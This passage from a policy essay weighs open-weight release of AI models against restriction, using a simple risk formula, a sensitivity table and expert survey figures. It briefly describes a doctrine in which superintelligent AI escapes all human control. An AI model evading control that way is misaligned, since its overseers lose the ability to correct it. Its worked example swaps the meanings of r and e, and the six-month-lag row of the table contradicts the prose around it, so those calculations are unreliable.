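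The dispute over distillation escalated in September, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

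Masnick thinks a crackdown would add nothing to safety, because tests would find a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. He also finds it odd to call distillation theft when the American labs trained on other people's writing and Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. He says several people he asked couldn't see how Moonshot would have had time to copy Fable 5, as is claimed, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 launched.

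His first argument is incomplete. If distillation shortens the lag between closed and open models, limiting it would improve safety by giving hospitals and software suppliers longer to prepare, but it would also let Anthropic charge more for longer. Officials could separate the two aims by acting against fake accounts and hidden resale of access while leaving ordinary distillation alone, as both Amodei and the signatories of the July letter say they want.

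Brookings expects a ban on Chinese models to invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate, and compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. If China responded to harsher American measures by keeping its best models at home, American users would lose access to them even without a US ban.

### Hardening society or limiting the spread

All these rules are meant to influence which models people can get. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, favours regulating capability rather than openness, but adds that institutions have to adapt to powerful AI being widely available. Some writers think this adaptation should be the main policy.

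The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor also led the work on marginal risk. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They doubt that governments can stop the spread of AI, since the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They argue that trying to stop it would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one failure could do enormous damage. They would instead strengthen defences closer to where the harm occurs. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is meant for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can examine the sender and the link.

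Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more active version in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means deliberately speeding up the development of technologies that protect more than they threaten. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and software that can be mathematically proven secure. He worries about concentrated power as well as catastrophe, so he prefers defences that don't put one authority in charge.

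Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI chips to the material for nuclear weapons and want governments to track the chips, stop smuggling, and make companies guard the weights of their strongest models. They also want to prevent terrorists and hostile states from obtaining models with catastrophic abilities, which rules out publishing those models' weights. Wang joined Meta a few months later to lead the laboratory that produced Muse Spark.

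The two sides make different assumptions about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think attackers have it in biology and against critical infrastructure, where a vaccine or a repair arrives long after the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can usually keep up if society invests in them, and note that defenders can use AI too. Buterin assumes only that people can shift the balance by choosing what to build, not that defence wins by default.

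Both strategies are hard to carry out. Nonproliferation fails if one capable developer publishes anyway, and the security it requires would favour companies that can afford guarded data centres. Resilience doesn't need every developer's consent and gives no laboratory control over the others, but somebody has to pay for it before an attack. It also takes time, and attackers needn't wait for businesses to adopt AI, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses do so slowly. In 2026 an open model matched Mythos 5's hacking ability after about five months.

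Buterin also suggested, in January 2025, that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in case defences are not ready in time. The cut would apply to industrial-scale hardware and leave laptops alone, so the largest companies would bear most of it.

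## Which assumptions decide between wider release and restriction?

People who fear both catastrophe and concentrated power can still disagree about whether to publish a powerful model, because they have different estimates of how much publication would change the chances of each. Simple arithmetic helps separate these disagreements.

### A formula both sides could accept

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Let q be the probability of catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control, that publication adds. Let r be the probability that, without publication, a few companies or officials gain power that nobody can later take away. Let e be the fraction of r that publication removes. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and we set aside other benefits such as cheaper services, publishing is better when r × e is greater than q.

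In an invented example, publishing cuts the chance of entrenched power by a relative 5% (r) and adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe (q). If the chance of entrenched power without publication (e) is 10%, publishing lowers it by 0.5 points, which is more than the added chance of catastrophe, so publishing is safer. If e is only 2%, publishing lowers it by 0.1 points, so withholding is safer. The break-even value of e is q divided by r, which here is 4%.

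Someone can therefore fear corporate power greatly and still oppose a release, because the release may do little to limit that power. If they put r at 20% but think publication would remove only 0.5% of it, they expect a benefit of 0.1 percentage points, which is still less than q. Someone who worries about engineered pandemics can likewise support publishing a model that would hardly help anyone cause one.

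All three quantities depend on forecasts and beliefs about causes, which people also tend to disagree about in wider debates over AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them scientists and technology executives. On existential risk, opposing guests seldom disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests are not a representative sample, and the study was not about open weights. Still, it suggests that better evidence could narrow the dispute, at least among people who haven't yet taken a side.

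### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the first invented case and changes one assumption in each row. A single change often affects two of the quantities.

| Changed assumption | r | e | q | r × e | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% | Publish |
| An equal model will appear in six months anyway | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | Withhold |
| The model is much more capable | 5% | 15% | 1% | 0.75% | Withhold |
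| Defenders gain more than attackers | 5% | 10% | −0.1% | 0.5% | Publish |
| Running the model takes a data centre | 5% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.15% | Publish |
| Law restrains concentrated power | 1% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% | Withhold |
| Catastrophe is three times as bad | 5% | 10% | 0.2%, counted as 0.6% | 0.5% | Withhold |

**How soon would someone else publish an equal model?** If a competitor is about to do so, publishing now only brings the benefits and dangers forward. Suppose these build up evenly over five years. Publishing six months early would then have a tenth of the full effect. It would reduce the danger from concentrated corporate power by 0.05 points and increase the danger from misuse by 0.02 points, so it would still be the safer choice. Restriction would be safer if half of the added misuse happened in those six months, before defenders had repaired their systems. The table uses this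 second case.

Open-weight developers often assume that withholding a model achieves little because others will soon match it. This was a reasonable assumption for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that the model was only 1.2 percentage points behind a leading closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding it would have prevented little misuse, but publishing it can't have done much to reduce concentrated power either. People who favor restriction assume that a few months' delay matters to defenders, or that governments can persuade several developers to wait. Supporters of decentralization who expect AI to speed up its own development also think months matter, because a company could use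 them to build a lasting lead.

**How capable is the model?** For a weak model, q is close to zero and the decision depends on ordinary benefits, which is why Amodei and the signatories of the July letter agree about such models. For very capable models, much depends on what people expect advanced AI to do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) divide expert opinion on this into three doctrines in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, though they note that many experts hedge between them.

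- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks, but will neither let one actor defeat all others militarily nor cause human extinction. This suggests a fairly low q. The doctrine still allows for extreme concentration of power, so r could be high, and the case for release then depends mainly on e.
- The dominance doctrine holds that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming military superiority. This makes r very high. Publication could reduce it, but only if it came before the leader was too far ahead to catch. People who want their own country to win would also object to giving rivals the model.
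- The extinction doctrine holds that superintelligent AI will escape everyone's control. Publishing such a system would not share out power, because no human group would have any. It would only increase the number of people who could set off the disaster.

**Do attackers or defenders gain more?** If defenders gain enough, q is negative, and publishing is safer even if it does nothing about concentrated power. The signatories of the letter come close to assuming this for cybersecurity. LeCun makes a similar assumption about persuasion, expecting each person's AI assistant to block manipulative messages from other AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers. All three could be right, because they are describing different risks, and q combines the changes in risk from every kind of catastrophe. If a release lowered the risk from cyberattacks by 0.1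 percentage points and raised the risk from biological weapons by 0.3, q would be 0.2%, as in the starting case.

**How much does compute matter once everyone has the same weights?** A government with a thousand times as many chips as a civic group can do far more with the same model, which lowers e. Compute also limits attackers. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes considerable resources and expertise, so well-resourced groups pose most of the added risk. Lone criminals would be largely unable to use such a model, as would most of the citizens it was meant to empower. The case for releasing it then depends on whether rival companies and regional governments would do more good with it than criminal organizations and hostile states would do harm.

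Whittaker and Konwinski both regard compute as a major obstacle. The letter's signatories expect open weights to spread power more easily, but they also want start-ups and researchers to have more compute. Public compute could raise e without raising q much, as long as the public body running it checks who uses it and for what.

**Can law restrain concentrated power?** If legislators and courts can restrain it, r is low and publication can do little to reduce it further. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei, who puts some faith in law, lists the balance of power between state and society among five areas that need rethinking. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside the essay. Many decentralizers expect large companies to influence any such law in their own favour. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that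 greater government authority over compute would centralize control of a crucial resource, and that corporations might try to use the state's power for their own ends. A rule that lowers q could therefore raise r.

Supporters of wider release and supporters of restriction both rely on law selectively. In his 2023 essay, Howard trusted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not to decide who may hold the model weights. Supporters of restriction often trust governments to control the weights but doubt that they can stop misuse after release. Either view could be right, but its supporters need to explain why law would work on one problem and fail on the other.

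**Which outcome is worse, and can people recover from it?** *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters, however severe, from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. Society could recover from a pandemic that killed a million people, but not from a dictatorship that AI made permanent, so decentralizers can argue that r deserves more weight.

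Supporters of restriction who fear extinction give more weight to q, as in the table's last row. Because a release can't be undone, they also have a good reason to wait when the evidence is poor, unless power might become entrenched in the meantime. High prices and a shortage of suppliers don't count toward r if competition law or new companies could correct them.

### Three positions in the formula

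Amodei, Whittaker and the signatories of the July letter have not published values for r, e and q, but their arguments imply rough ones.

Microsoft and the other signatories assume a high e and a low q. They write that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse, but expect openness to help defenders. Most of their case for a high e concerns markets. Open models may well give customers cheaper services and more choice without doing much to stop a president or chief executive from seizing power, so we can learn little about e from evidence about prices.

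In his July reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei attributes most of r to a danger that publishing models wouldn't reduce. His main fear is that an authoritarian state will have the most powerful models, which it might never publish. Suppose this accounts for 4 of the 5 points of r in the starting case, and publishing American models would remove a tenth of the remaining point. Publishing would then remove 0.1 of the 5 points, so e is 2%, the value at which withholding was safer. Amodei would rather reduce the larger part of r with chip controls. He doesn't assume a value for q and wants tests to determine it.

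Whittaker assumes a high r and a low e. She thinks open models leave the large companies with their distribution networks, economies of scale and power to set technical standards. She also complains that open models distract from other remedies, a drawback the formula omits. If a government published a model instead of limiting corporate power more directly, the release could leave power more concentrated than before. But Whittaker hardly mentions q, so her critique is not an argument for restriction. When e and q are both small, ordinary uses such as Signal's face-blurring tool are reason enough to publish.

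### How experts rank the dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage, for example to democracy. They rated only the risks they knew well, but could choose their three top concerns from the full list.

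| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

The experts took both sides' fears about equally seriously. The 95% interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization, so the gap between the two is well within the uncertainty. It would be hard to argue from these answers that one danger is so much greater that the other can be ignored.

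However, the percentages can't be put into the formula. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks is the total risk, including what governments might do with their own systems, whereas q is only the risk that one release adds. The study's definition of power centralization is much broader than permanent control by a few people, because it includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which remedies would work, so the study contains nothing about e.

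The absolute figures may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse catastrophes, one of which had a threshold of 800 million deaths. The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes, which have few precedents.

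### What the formula leaves out

The two dangers can cause each other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that an overreaction to misuse could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. If a quarter of catastrophes led governments to take emergency powers and never give them up, publishing would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of entrenched power in the starting case (0.2% × 25%). This is on top of the 0.2 points it adds to the risk of catastrophe.

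Concentration can also lead to catastrophe, because the few people in control might misuse AI themselves or fail to contain it. If a tenth of entrenched regimes caused a catastrophe, publishing would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points (0.5% × 10%) by making such regimes less likely. With these invented fractions the two effects cancel out, but with other fractions they could decide a close case.

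*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses a related trade-off. Publishing a powerful model's weights makes misuse and misalignment harder to prevent, but keeping the model in a few hands concentrates power, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. They think a slower race between developers, outside risk assessments and clearer liability for harm are among the measures that could reduce both misuse and loss of control. People who disagree about whether to release weights could still support these measures, although a badly designed rule might strengthen the largest companies.

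Nobody has measured r, e or q for any actual release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes even the effect of a release on risk as complex to estimate and dependent on context. If r could be from 1% to 20% and q from 0.05% to 1%, the break-even value of e could be from 0.25% to 100%. The formula can't settle an argument with ranges that wide, but using it can make people state how much good they think a release would do and which evidence would change their minds.

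Developers can also choose something between publishing a model and withholding it, such as the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose or the staged releases that Casper and colleagues describe. Each option has its own e and q. In the earlier case, publishing removes 2% of r and leaves the world 0.1 points worse off. If gated access removed 1% of r and added 0.02 points of catastrophe, it would leave the world 0.03 points better off, which beats both publishing the model and keeping it closed. But this assumes that gated access reduces concentrated power at all. It may not if one company chooses all the users, and it could make the concentration worse if a government takes over the choice.
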